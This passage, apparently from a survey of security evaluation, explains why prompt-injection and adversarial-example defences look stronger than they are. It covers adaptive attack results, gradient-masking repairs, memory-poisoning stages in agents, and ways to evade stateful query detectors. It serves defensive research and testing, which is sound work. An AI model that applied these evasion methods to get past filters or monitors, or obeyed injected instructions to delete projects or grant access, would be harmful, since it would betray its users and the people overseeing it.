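He and colleagues also offer an explanation for the gap. Most defences try to judge whether text looks like an injection, but the attacker writes the text and can change how it looks without changing the instruction it contains. Their own defence trains the model to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite. They report that none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against it. The idea is attractive, but the people who built the defence also ran these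 attacks, as with many defences that were later broken.

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, ran static and adaptive attacks on the same 13 datasets, which makes the comparison cleaner. Their adaptive attack uses a small language model to rewrite an injection in ten styles, then revises it according to whether the defence blocked it or the model ignored it. The table gives average success rates, with the better of two static attacks in the first column. Usefulness is the average score on ordinary tasks without an attack.

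| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| PISanitizer | 11% | 86% | 74% |
| DataSentinel | 26% | 45% | 55% |
| PIGuard | 27% | 79% | 72% |
| PromptGuard | 30% | 92% | 66% |
| DataFilter | 37% | 58% | 63% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 74% |
| Attention-Tracker | 0% | 1% | 15% |

Static tests are an unreliable way to choose between defences because they understate some defences' weaknesses more than others'. PISanitizer performs far better than DataFilter under static attack but far worse under adaptive attack. A developer who relied on the static results would probably choose PISanitizer, since it appears to stop nearly every attack without making the model less useful. Attention-Tracker withstands the adaptive attack, but it blocks so much legitimate material that the model can hardly complete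 its tasks.

Geng and colleagues also tested the same defences on several older benchmarks with fixed attacks. On three of these, the attack success rate was 0% against both PromptGuard and PIGuard. Under the adaptive attack, it was 92% against PromptGuard and 79% against PIGuard. The tasks also differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

Jain and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The success rates against the three models were 0.0%, 0.0% and 1.0% respectively in the first round, and 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% over all 15 rounds. An earlier abstract for the ICML conference gives slightly higher figures. Both sets of rates come from the same transcripts, so they differ only in the number of rounds counted. The rates were still rising when the battles ended.

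### Success plotted against budget

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the attacker spent, so it is better to report a curve. For each scenario $i$, the tester records $T_i$, the number of queries the attacker needed for the first success. The curve then gives the share of all $N$ scenarios that the attacker has broken within $k$ queries:

$$S(k)=\frac{\text{number of scenarios with } T_i\le k}{N}$$

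Scenarios that the attacker never breaks have to stay in $N$. Nasr and colleagues leave them out when they report the median number of queries before the first success. For Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the search broke only 47% of scenarios within 800 queries, so the median over all scenarios is more than 800. The reported median is 73.5, which makes the defence look easier to beat than it was.

Some of the strongest evidence that budgets matter comes from a Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026). A group of 16 agents that exchanged notes about what had worked attacked seven models in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 queries per scenario. Against the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the attackers' success rate $S(k)$ rose from 13% of scenarios after 150 queries to 34% after 320. By comparison,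 attacks carried over from a public contest succeed against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time.

The attacks behind the 34% aimed to make the model call an irrelevant but mostly harmless tool, such as one that logs a health reading, so the figure does not mean that a third of such attacks would harm a user. Kurakin and colleagues chose this goal to test whether the model obeys stray instructions separately from whether it knows what is dangerous. The model might have refused a more obviously harmful request. The researchers also switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model.

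Every such curve describes the results of a particular attacker. The agents that achieved 13% in 150 queries also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When three weaker Gemini models attacked instead, Argon resisted in 100% of scenarios over the same number of queries. (In a further comparison, the figure for one of these pairings was 99.1%.) By the rule of three, no successes in 100 scenarios correctly gives an upper limit of about 3%, but only for the attacker that produced the data. The stronger attacker's success rate was more than four times that limit.

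Attackers also did better when they could reuse earlier strategies. In one run against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon's agents started with no recorded strategies and could not save any, and the model resisted 35% of the attacks over 150 queries. When the agents could carry strategies from one scenario to the next, the model resisted 5%. A test that makes the attacker start afresh for every scenario can therefore understate what the same attacker would achieve over a long campaign.

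Many curves rise quickly and then flatten, and it is tempting to read the level at which they flatten as the attacker's limit. But a curve can flatten even when every scenario will eventually fall. Suppose that the attacker learns nothing and that each attempt on scenario $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. The expected curve is

$$S(k)=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k$$

The share of scenarios broken within $k$ queries rises more slowly as $k$ grows, because the attacker tends to break the easy scenarios first, leaving the hard ones. Suppose each query has a success probability $p_i$ of 5% in half the scenarios and 0.05% in the other half. The attacker breaks 52% of the scenarios within 100 queries and 55% within 200. A tester who stopped there would probably conclude that the defence holds in almost half the scenarios. But the attacker breaks 66% within 800 queries and over 99% within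 10,000.

A flat curve shows that this attacker gains little from a few more queries of the same kind, but another attacker might gain more. The search that Nasr and colleagues ran mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. In 29 scenarios that the contest also covered, it reached 69% after 800 queries, while the human participants together broke all 29. The comparison was uneven, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had one run without restarts. Of the three people who tried every scenario, the best managed 75%, and the search beat the other two. The humans' advantage came largely from having many different people try, which fits the earlier point that varied attacks are less likely to all miss the same weakness.

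An attack's success rate can also stay near zero for a long time and then jump. Deep and colleagues saw this in their long campaigns against chatbots with secrets. Nasr and colleagues saw it with Data Sentinel, where the attacking model failed at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly improved on them. A tester with a smaller budget would have stopped before the jump and reported a strong defence.

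Argon's curve may even be getting steeper. If the attackers had learned nothing, going from 150 to 320 queries could have raised their expected success rate from 13% to at most about 28%, because the slope of the formula above can only fall. They reached 34%, though with only 100 scenarios, chance could explain the difference. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that 320 queries were enough to find most of the weaknesses.

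A useful plot has a separate curve for each attacker, marks where each one stopped, and includes the undefended system on the same axes. Budgets often span several orders of magnitude, so a logarithmic scale for queries helps. If several quite different attackers levelled off at the same low success rate, but all quickly broke the undefended system, that would be far better evidence of strength than any one flat curve.

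### Does an unlimited attacker make a fair test?

Developers sometimes object that no real attacker has unlimited time and money. A filter that stops nine out of ten criminals is worth having even if a well-funded laboratory could get past it, and useful defences will fail a test that assumes an attacker with the laboratory's resources.

This objection has some merit. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers, and a static test is a reasonable way to check such a claim if its attacks resemble what those attackers currently send. The objection also has merit when an attack requires unusual access, such as access to the model parameters that Zhan and colleagues used. And a deployed system may cut off someone who sends hundreds of suspicious emails, though defences that track queries have their own problems, discussed later.

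But most of the attacks in this section didn't need anything close to unlimited resources. In Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defence and model. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 320 queries, which a real attacker could realistically send.

Nasr and colleagues' main reply is that a defence does not offer the kind of security cryptography does if it can be broken by a cluster of processors running for 24 hours. A defence can legitimately rely on the attacker's limited resources, as cryptography does, but breaking good cryptography would take more computation than any existing technology can deliver.

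Developers may still make the more modest claim that their defence increases the effort an attack takes. They have to state how much effort, or nobody can refute the claim, which is the same fault as in Herley's "sufficiently motivated attacker". A tester can't check "This filter makes attacks harder", but can check "An outsider who sees only the agent's replies needs at least 5,000 emails to get one injection through" by sending 5,000 emails. Failing to break the defence with 200 emails would then provide almost no evidence for the claim.

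We can roughly estimate what one defence achieves by this standard from Nasr and colleagues' figures. On undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries, and the search broke every scenario. With the Protect AI detector, the median was 30 queries, and the search broke 90% of scenarios. The detector therefore roughly doubled the number of queries an attacker needed, or slightly more if we count the unbroken scenarios. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a loss few operators would accept for that much protection.

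The cost per victim can be much lower than the cost of the search, because an attacker who has found a working email can send it to many people. In Jain and colleagues' replays, a successful attack worked again on the same model about two-thirds of the time. At that rate, if a search costs $500 and the attacker sends the result to 1,000 mailboxes run by the same agent, each victim costs 75 cents. A defence that made the search ten times as expensive would raise this to $7.50, which is still cheap if the attack gives access to someone's bank account. Blocking the email after its first ten deliveries would raise the original 75 cents to about $75, because the $500 search would then yield only about seven victims. A developer who claims to raise the attacker's costs should therefore state how long a successful attack keeps working as well as how much it costs to find.

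## Attacks that break down in the search, the execution or the scoring

An attack can aim at the right weakness and still fail for a technical reason. The search may fail to find a working input, the agent may start the attacker's task but not finish it, or the test software may not count a success. Failed searches are best documented for image classifiers, because researchers have often repaired the attack, rerun it and measured how much the fault had exaggerated the defence's strength.

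### How a gradient guides a search

An image has thousands of pixel values, so an attacker cannot try every permitted alteration. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate the gradient instead, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the classifier's loss $L$ would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient again at the new image, and repeats. One step of the usual method is

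$$x_{i+1}=\text{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y))\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj moves the image back inside the allowance $\epsilon$ if the step took it outside.

The search depends entirely on the slope at the current image. If a defence makes that slope zero, random or misleading, the search can fail even when a small change to the image would fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking.

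Suppose a classifier looks at one brightness value $x$ between 0 and 1, and the defence first rounds it to the nearest tenth. Let $g(x)$ be the rounded value and let the loss be $L=10\,g(x)-3.5$, with the classifier making a mistake whenever $L$ is positive. The attacker starts at 0.32 and may change the value by up to 0.05. The defence rounds 0.32 to 0.3, so $L=-0.5$ and the classifier is right. A tiny change to $x$ leaves the rounded value at 0.3, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. But 0.36 is within the allowance and rounds to 0.4, which gives $L=0.5$. The tester would report that the attack failed, even though changing $x$ by 0.04 causes a mistake.

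### Repairing the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three causes of the problem and gives a fix for each.

Rounding is an example of a step that has no useful derivative. The repair is to run the real defence when calculating the output, but to replace the awkward step with a smooth approximation when calculating the slope. Many defences clean up an image without changing it much, so that $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can then treat the cleaning step as if it did nothing:

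$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the rounding example, the slope becomes 10 instead of zero, so the search moves upwards and reaches 0.36 after two steps of 0.02. The attacker still has to run the real defence to get the output. When Athalye and his co-authors used the approximation for both the output and the slope, the attack became many times less effective or stopped working.

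Randomness is the second cause. If a defence resizes each image at random, or randomly switches off parts of the network, the gradient changes from one run to the next. Suppose the true average slope is 1, but single measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. A single measurement then points the wrong way 46% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Write $f(x,r)$ for the classifier's output when the randomness takes the value $r$. The repair is to average the gradient of the loss over many draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$:

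$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x,r),y)\big]\approx\frac{\nabla_x L(f(x,r_1),y)+\dots+\nabla_x L(f(x,r_n),y)}{n}$$

In this example, averaging 400 draws cuts the chance of a wrong direction to about 2%. Attacks on real defences may need far fewer. Ten draws per step gave useful gradients against a defence that randomly drops parts of the network.

Finally, a defence may pass the image through a long chain of calculations. The slope of the chain is the product of the slopes of its steps, so fifty steps with a slope of one half each give a total slope below $10^{-15}$. Steps with slopes above one make the total very large instead. An attacker can sometimes avoid the chain by searching over a different variable $z$, with $x=h(z)$, where $h$ is chosen so that the defence leaves $h(z)$ unchanged. The attacker can also replace the whole chain with the approximation used for rounding.

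### Nine defences in 2018, thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues used these repairs to attack defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The repaired attacks circumvented six of those seven completely and the other partially, within the threat models set by the original papers.

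The usual measure is accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. A lower figure means a more successful attack. One defence resized and padded images at random. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one, covering more of the random choices, as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over the randomness reduced accuracy to 0%. Another defence used a generative model to clean up each image, and its developers thought this made the chain of calculations too long to attack from end to end. An attack that used a smooth approximation reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

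Two of the nine defences withstood the new attacks. One was adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. Its accuracy under the new attacks was 47%, in line with its developers' claims. Another team had combined adversarial training with an encoding that turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, and had reported 80% accuracy. The repaired attack reduced this to 30%, less than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The team had trained its classifier against an attack that the encoding had made ineffective, so the classifier never learned to resist an effective one.

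The sample covered every defence of this type at one conference, so seven in nine is a fair guide to how common the fault was there. Defenders responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had undergone some adaptive test, and circumvented every one. In most cases, they reduced accuracy to that of an undefended classifier. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

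They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general. But they reported results for every defence they selected, and their attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the original testers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced.

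A recurring fault was a badly chosen loss. Suppose a search minimises the classifier's confidence in the correct label. One alteration leaves 40% for the correct label and 30% for each of two others, so the classifier is still right. Another leaves 48% for the correct label and 52% for another label, so the classifier is wrong. The search selects the first alteration, which fails, because 40 is lower than 48. Even a perfect search can fail with such a loss, and neither a better gradient nor a larger attack budget will help. Attacks on language models can have the same fault. If a judge grades attempts from 1 to 10 and gives high grades to emails that merely sound persuasive, the search will produce persuasive emails that the agent ignores.

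### Warning signs of a broken search

A tester can often notice a masked gradient without knowing its cause, because some results are impossible or very unlikely if the search works properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can, and should never do worse.
- One large step beats many small ones, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
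- The attack does not reach full success when the tester removes the limit on alterations. An attacker without a limit could replace the image with a picture of something else.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.
- Random sampling finds damaging alterations where the gradient search found none.

The published results for the ones-and-zeros encoding included one of these signs. The white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on a different model reduced it to 67%. Comparing the two figures would have shown that the true accuracy under attack was at most 67% and that the white-box attack was faulty.

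It soon became common to check for the five signs and, if none appeared, conclude that the robustness was real. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. The classifier labelled 65.4% of attacked images correctly without the noise and 70.3% with it. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 62.7%, lower than without the defence. When the attack could make larger changes to the images, accuracy was 50.9% without the noise, 60.6% with it, and 44.5% when the attack averaged its gradients.

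The list probably failed here because the noise weakened the search without stopping it, so attacks with many steps still beat attacks with one, as expected. The signs are based on comparing attacks with each other, so they can show that one attack is doing worse than it should, but not that all of them are doing somewhat badly.

### When the gradient is correct and still misleads

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a fault that can occur without noise or rounding. Attackers often try to close the gap between the classifier's scores for the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. They can lower the first score or raise the second, and the gradient adds the two effects together. If one effect is much larger at the starting point, it determines the direction of the whole search.

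In their illustration, the attacker can move a single input left or right by up to two units. Moving right lowers the correct label's score quickly, so the search goes right until it reaches the limit, where the classifier is still correct. To fool the classifier, the attacker has to go left, where the rival label's score rises. The gradient at the starting point is accurate, but it only describes how the scores change near that point.

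Ma and colleagues built an attack that pursues the two effects separately before combining them, and tried it on 17 defences. One defence, Adv-Interp, kept 73% accuracy against the usual gradient attack, the highest of the 17. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 45%. AutoAttack, an existing collection of four attacks, reduced it to 36%, which put the defence in fifteenth place and showed that even 45% overstated its robustness.

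They checked Adv-Interp and three other affected defences for all five warning signs. On Adv-Interp, a one-step attack succeeded on 23% of images and a many-step attack on 28%. Two black-box attacks succeeded on 11% and 25%, random sampling found no adversarial images, and an attack with no limit on how much it could change the image succeeded every time. A tester would expect these results from a sound evaluation. A much larger budget of 100 restarts with 400 steps each reduced accuracy only from about 72% to 71%.

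Label smoothing, a common training technique, can produce the effect on its own. It encourages the classifier to spread its confidence evenly over the wrong labels. Adding it to an ordinary classifier with no defence raised accuracy under the usual attack from 0% to 11%, but accuracy under the new attack stayed at 0%. Adding it to an adversarially trained classifier raised the apparent accuracy from 45% to 51% and left accuracy under the new attack almost unchanged. A developer could, in good faith, have published that six-point gain as an improvement.

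### Faults in the attack program

Some of these faults leave traces in the attack's records. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduces six automatic checks, which look for missing gradients, unstable outputs, discarded successes, a search that was still improving when it stopped, an attack that beats a stand-in model but not the real defence, and an attack that fails even with no limit on alterations. Each check suggests how to repair the attack. The table shows accuracy under the original attack and after the repairs, on 100 images per defence.

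| Defence | Faults in the original attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients too small to compute | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Erratic gradients, discarded successes, search stopped early | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Erratic gradients, discarded successes, search stopped early | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Search stopped after 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
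| JPEG compression | Attack built on the undefended model | 74% | 1% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Search stopped early, very small gradients | 77% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Search stopped early or became trapped | 75% | 3% |

Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences that others had already shown to be badly tested, so the table demonstrates the repairs but does not measure how common the faults are. They also ran the checks on two evaluations they considered sound and found no faults. One of those classifiers kept 48% accuracy, so the checks do not flag every defence that survives.

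Some attack programs found an image that fooled the classifier and then discarded it. This is the clearest documented case of a test recording a successful attack as a failure. A search can take another step after finding such an image and reach one that does not fool the classifier, and many programs returned only the last image. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the standard gradient attack as implemented in the four most widely used Python libraries for such tests. The program discarded successful results for 23% of the images in the original attack on k-winners-take-all and 33% in the attack on random transformations. Keeping the best image found so far fixes the flaw.

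A related problem is that AutoAttack returns the original image when its search fails. This is harmless if testers are attacking the model directly. But testers sometimes run the search on a stand-in model and then try the result on the real one, because an alteration that narrowly fails on one model may work on another. If the search on the stand-in fails, they end up testing the real model with an unaltered image, which has almost no chance of fooling it.

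A warning from these checks is a reason to investigate, but does not by itself show that the published figure is wrong. Pintor and colleagues also tested six well-regarded robust classifiers, and on all six the search sometimes failed even with no limit on alterations. They called these evaluations unreliable. One of the six, trained with extra unlabelled images, kept 55% or 59% accuracy in their tests, depending on the attack. Ma and colleagues measured the same defence with AutoAttack and found 59.6%. Either the original figure was about right despite the warning, or both teams' attacks missed the same weakness. The absence of a warning does not prove that an evaluation is sound either, because, as Pintor and colleagues point out, the checks detect only known faults.

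### Where an attack on an agent stopped

An attack on an agent usually has to get through several stages, and a single success rate does not show which of them stopped it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured the stages separately for agents that save information between sessions. The attacker gets the agent to store something in one session and hopes it will influence another. For this to work, the agent has to write the material to its memory or files, a later session has to load it into the text the model reads (the researchers call this incorporation), and the model has to act on it (activation). If $N$ is the number of attempts and $N_W$, $N_I$ and $N_A$ are the numbers that get through each stage, then

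$$\frac{N_A}{N}=\frac{N_W}{N}\times\frac{N_I}{N_W}\times\frac{N_A}{N_I}$$

The benchmark has 486 cases in simulated shopping, travel and finance services, and the researchers ran each case three times. Overall, 41.9% of attempts succeeded. Two of the five models had fairly similar overall results in the shopping service:

| Model | Written | Incorporated, if written | Activated, if incorporated | Overall |
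|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |

GLM-5.1 usually declined to store the material, but it acted on what it did store whenever a later session loaded it. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, stored nearly everything and then often failed to act on it. The rates suggest that these agents need different defences. A filter on what enters memory would add little to GLM-5.1's own filtering, while an attacker who found another way to get text into its memory would succeed almost every time. However, the material that GLM-5.1 stored may have been the least suspicious, and the model might resist the rest at a later stage.

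The stages also help to explain a 0% success rate. In the shopping service, attacks that tried to bias the agent's choices, for instance between products, never succeeded against either model. The overall success rate doesn't show that they probably failed at different stages. With GLM-5.1, activation was 100%, so these attacks can't have reached that stage, and the low write rate suggests that most were never stored. Llama-3.1-8B stored 96.3% of all material, so it must have stored most of these attacks and then failed to load them or act on them.

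Xie and colleagues also recorded why attempts failed. Of the failures to write, 71.3% were explicit refusals. Of the failures to incorporate, 79.4% occurred because the agent never searched its memory. A refusal looks like resistance, but it may depend on the wording of the attack. When the agent doesn't search, the failure is mostly luck, since another user might ask a question that prompts a search. Incorporation was 100% when the attacker's material was in a place the agent always loads, and roughly 50% when the agent had to search for it.

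The attacker's goal mattered even more than the storage location. Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, attempts to change the agent's actions 35.5%, and attempts to bias its choices 6.8%. Over half of the failures at the activation stage occurred because the agent kept to its existing decision criteria. A tester who tried only to bias choices could have reported a low attack success rate for agents that readily accept false facts.

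### Agents too clumsy to be dangerous

An agent may accept an attacker's instruction but fail to carry it out properly. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on working copies of a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. The attacker can write only what an ordinary user could, such as a post or a comment. The 21 attacker goals include deleting a project and adding an outsider as one of its owners, and the researchers checked by hand that each goal could be achieved in the test environment.

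Injections diverted agents from the user's task in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the agent, but the agents completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 50.0% and 3.6%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence" in a later version of their abstract.

This kind of safety is likely to disappear because it depends on agents lacking skills that developers are trying to give them. To add an outsider to a project, an agent has to find the right page, fill in a form and remember what it was doing, and it needs the same skills to serve its user. Suppose a better agent is diverted as often as the one based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in half of all cases, but finishes 90% of the attacker's tasks it starts. The attack success rate would then rise from 3.6% to 45% with no change to the defences.

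The same study contains weak evidence of this. OpenAI's o1 was diverted most often, in 85.7% of cases, and also completed the attacker's goal most often, in 16.7%. It finished about a fifth of the attacks that diverted it, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 finished about one in fourteen. The comparison is rough because the models ran in different agent programs. More capable models may also become harder to divert, which would reduce the number of attacks they complete, though direct injections still often succeeded against the two 2026 models in *ANGLER*.

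An agent's clumsiness also makes a defence hard to test. The GPT-4o agent completed the attacker's goal in 1.2% of cases, or about one of the benchmark's 84, so a defence that did nothing could easily have recorded no completed attacks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) avoids this problem by counting an attack as successful once it diverts the agent, whether or not the agent finishes the attacker's task. Its defence blocked every attack by that standard, which is much better evidence than zero completed goals. But the standard counts a harmless detour the same as a deleted project, so a reader who wants to know the damage needs both the diversion rate and the completion rate.

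An attack can fail because the agent never reads it. In one of WASP's tasks, the user asks the agent to post a fixed comment on a reported software problem, and the injection is in the problem's description. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that the agent can post the comment without reading the description. The paper therefore changes the task so that the right comment depends on the description. An agent that didn't follow the injection in the original task may have resisted it or may have had no reason to read it, and the change removes the second explanation.

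### Successes that the scoring rule cannot record

Scoring rules for agents can also count a successful attack as a failure. *Heads of Security* (2026) tests a defence on AgentDojo and a related benchmark, ending any run that exceeds 12,288 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). The scoring program then records both the user's task and the attacker's task as failed, even if the agent has already done what the attacker wanted, such as forwarding confidential emails. The researchers don't report any such case, and they reduced the risk on AgentDojo by leaving out tasks that could exceed the limit on the undefended model.

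Counting runs that hit the limit as failed attacks can favour some defences over others. If a defence makes the model write more before each action, more runs will hit the limit and the attack success rate will fall for that reason alone. The user's task also fails in those runs, so a reader can check for a matching drop in usefulness. It is better to score what the agent did before the run stopped and report the number of stopped runs separately.

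Someone has to read the recorded failures to find successes that the scorer missed. Nasr and colleagues checked only the recorded successes, which cannot reveal these errors. Xie and colleagues used fixed checks where they could and an AI judge elsewhere, then compared a random sample of the judge's decisions with human ones and found over 98% agreement. Even with such high agreement, the remaining errors can matter a great deal when recorded successes are rare. Suppose a test records 10 successes and 990 failures, and someone reads 100 of the failures without finding a mistake. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the failures could still be missed successes. That would be about 30 attacks, three times as many as the test recorded.

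## State the defence keeps between trials

A defence can also stop an attack because of what happened in earlier trials. Many systems keep a history of each user's queries, flag accounts for suspicious activity, limit how many requests an account can send, or save notes from past conversations. If the tester doesn't record or control this information, it is hidden state, and two identical attacks can have different results depending on what came before them.

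A rate limit is the simplest case. Suppose a mail service accepts 50 emails a day from each sender and a tester sends 200. The last 150 never reach the filter. A test program that counts undelivered emails as failed attacks would report an attack success rate of at most 25%, even if the filter stopped nothing. An account flag is harder to notice. It might move the sender to a stricter filter after the third suspicious email without any error message.

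### A detector that compares each query with earlier ones

A black-box attacker usually finds an adversarial example by sending many slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. A stateful detector checks for this pattern across inputs instead of checking each input alone. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first such defence for image classifiers.

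Their detector stores each user's recent queries. A neural network $E$ converts every image into a short list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists. When a new image $x$ arrives, the detector finds the $k$ most similar stored images $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(k)}$ and calculates their average distance from it:

$$d_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert E(x)-E(x_{(i)})\rVert_2$$

If the average falls below a threshold, the detector reports an attack, and the operator can ban the account immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query caused the ban. Chen and colleagues used $k=50$ and set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger it.

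As a small example, let $k=4$, let the threshold be 0.05, and let $E$ reduce each image to a single number. The classifier mislabels any image with a value above 0.36. An attacker sends images with the values 0.30, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, and the classifier labels all four correctly. The fifth image has the value 0.37, which would fool the classifier, but its distances from the first four are 0.07, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. Their average is 0.045, which is below the threshold, so the detector rejects the image. If the attacker sent the same image from a fresh account, it would have no stored neighbours, so the detector would let it through and the attack would succeed.

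The rejection protects against someone who has to search for a working image from one account, but not against someone who already has the image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector cannot catch an attack that someone prepares on another model and sends once.

### Counting accounts as well as successes

Chen and colleagues first tried two existing attacks unchanged. Both eventually achieved a 100% success rate, but one averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections per image, while the other averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, losing 288 accounts for one misclassified image is a considerable obstacle. A tester who ended each run at the first detection could have reported a 0% success rate from the same experiment.

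The paper also introduced the first counter-attack, query blinding. The attacker alters each query so that the sequence no longer looks repetitive, while trying to keep the answers informative. Simple alterations, such as changing the brightness, made the attack much less reliable. The best of them succeeded 55% of the time and still triggered 264 detections. A neural network trained to disguise the images succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. Chen and colleagues concluded that attackers could weaken the defence but not defeat it.

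They also estimated how long this attack would take someone using a single account without ever being detected. If the service stored queries for 100 hours, the attacker would have to wait 97 times for the store to empty, which would take over a year. An ordinary rate limit offers much less protection. Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute at the time, enough to send all 13,400 of this attack's queries in under eight minutes.

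### Why the threshold cannot simply be stricter

A stricter detector catches more attacks but also more ordinary users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived limits on how well a detector can do both. In a one-number version of their simplest model, the detector rounds each query to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if an earlier query rounded to the same value. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to a starting value. If $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, the detection rate $D$ satisfies

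$$D\le 1-\big(2-2\Phi(0.5/\beta)\big)(1-\alpha)$$

With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector can catch at most 95% of the attacker's queries when $\beta=0.25$, but only 38% when $\beta=1$. So an attacker can avoid detection by spreading the queries out, although widely spread queries are less useful for a precise search. The defender can respond by flagging less similar queries, but then more ordinary queries trigger the alarm. Hooda and colleagues found the same trade-off in two published detectors, using up to a million images from each of two collections.

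### From almost 0% to almost 100%

By 2023, newer detectors compared each query with a store of past queries from all users, so attackers could no longer escape their query history by opening a new account. These detectors also rejected suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. Blacklight's developers had reported a 0% success rate for every attack they tried on their detector. They cleared its store once a day and estimated that an attacker who waited for each clearing would need about three years to complete an attack.

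*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the existing attacks' zero success rates. But each rejection shows the attacker that a query was too close to an earlier one, and the paper's adaptive attacks used this information to space their queries. The table shows the success rates of two attacks, one based on random search and one that estimates gradients, against Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA. Each cell gives three rates, first when the attack stops at the first rejection, then when it tries another query instead, and then when it also adjusts the spacing.

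| Detector and images | Random search | Gradient estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, small images | 0% → 79% → 81% | 0% → 0% → 98% |
| Blacklight, larger photographs | 0% → 71% → 93% | 0% → 0% → 50% |
| PIHA, small images | 0% → 74% → 67% | 0% → 0% → 95% |
| PIHA, larger photographs | 0% → 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% → 96% |

Feng and colleagues tested six attacks on four datasets. For every combination of dataset and detector, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

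For random search, most of the original robustness came from ending each run at the first rejection. Few real attackers would stop there when they could send another query. The zero success rates for gradient estimation were better evidence of robustness, because retrying did not help until the attack adjusted the spacing of its queries.

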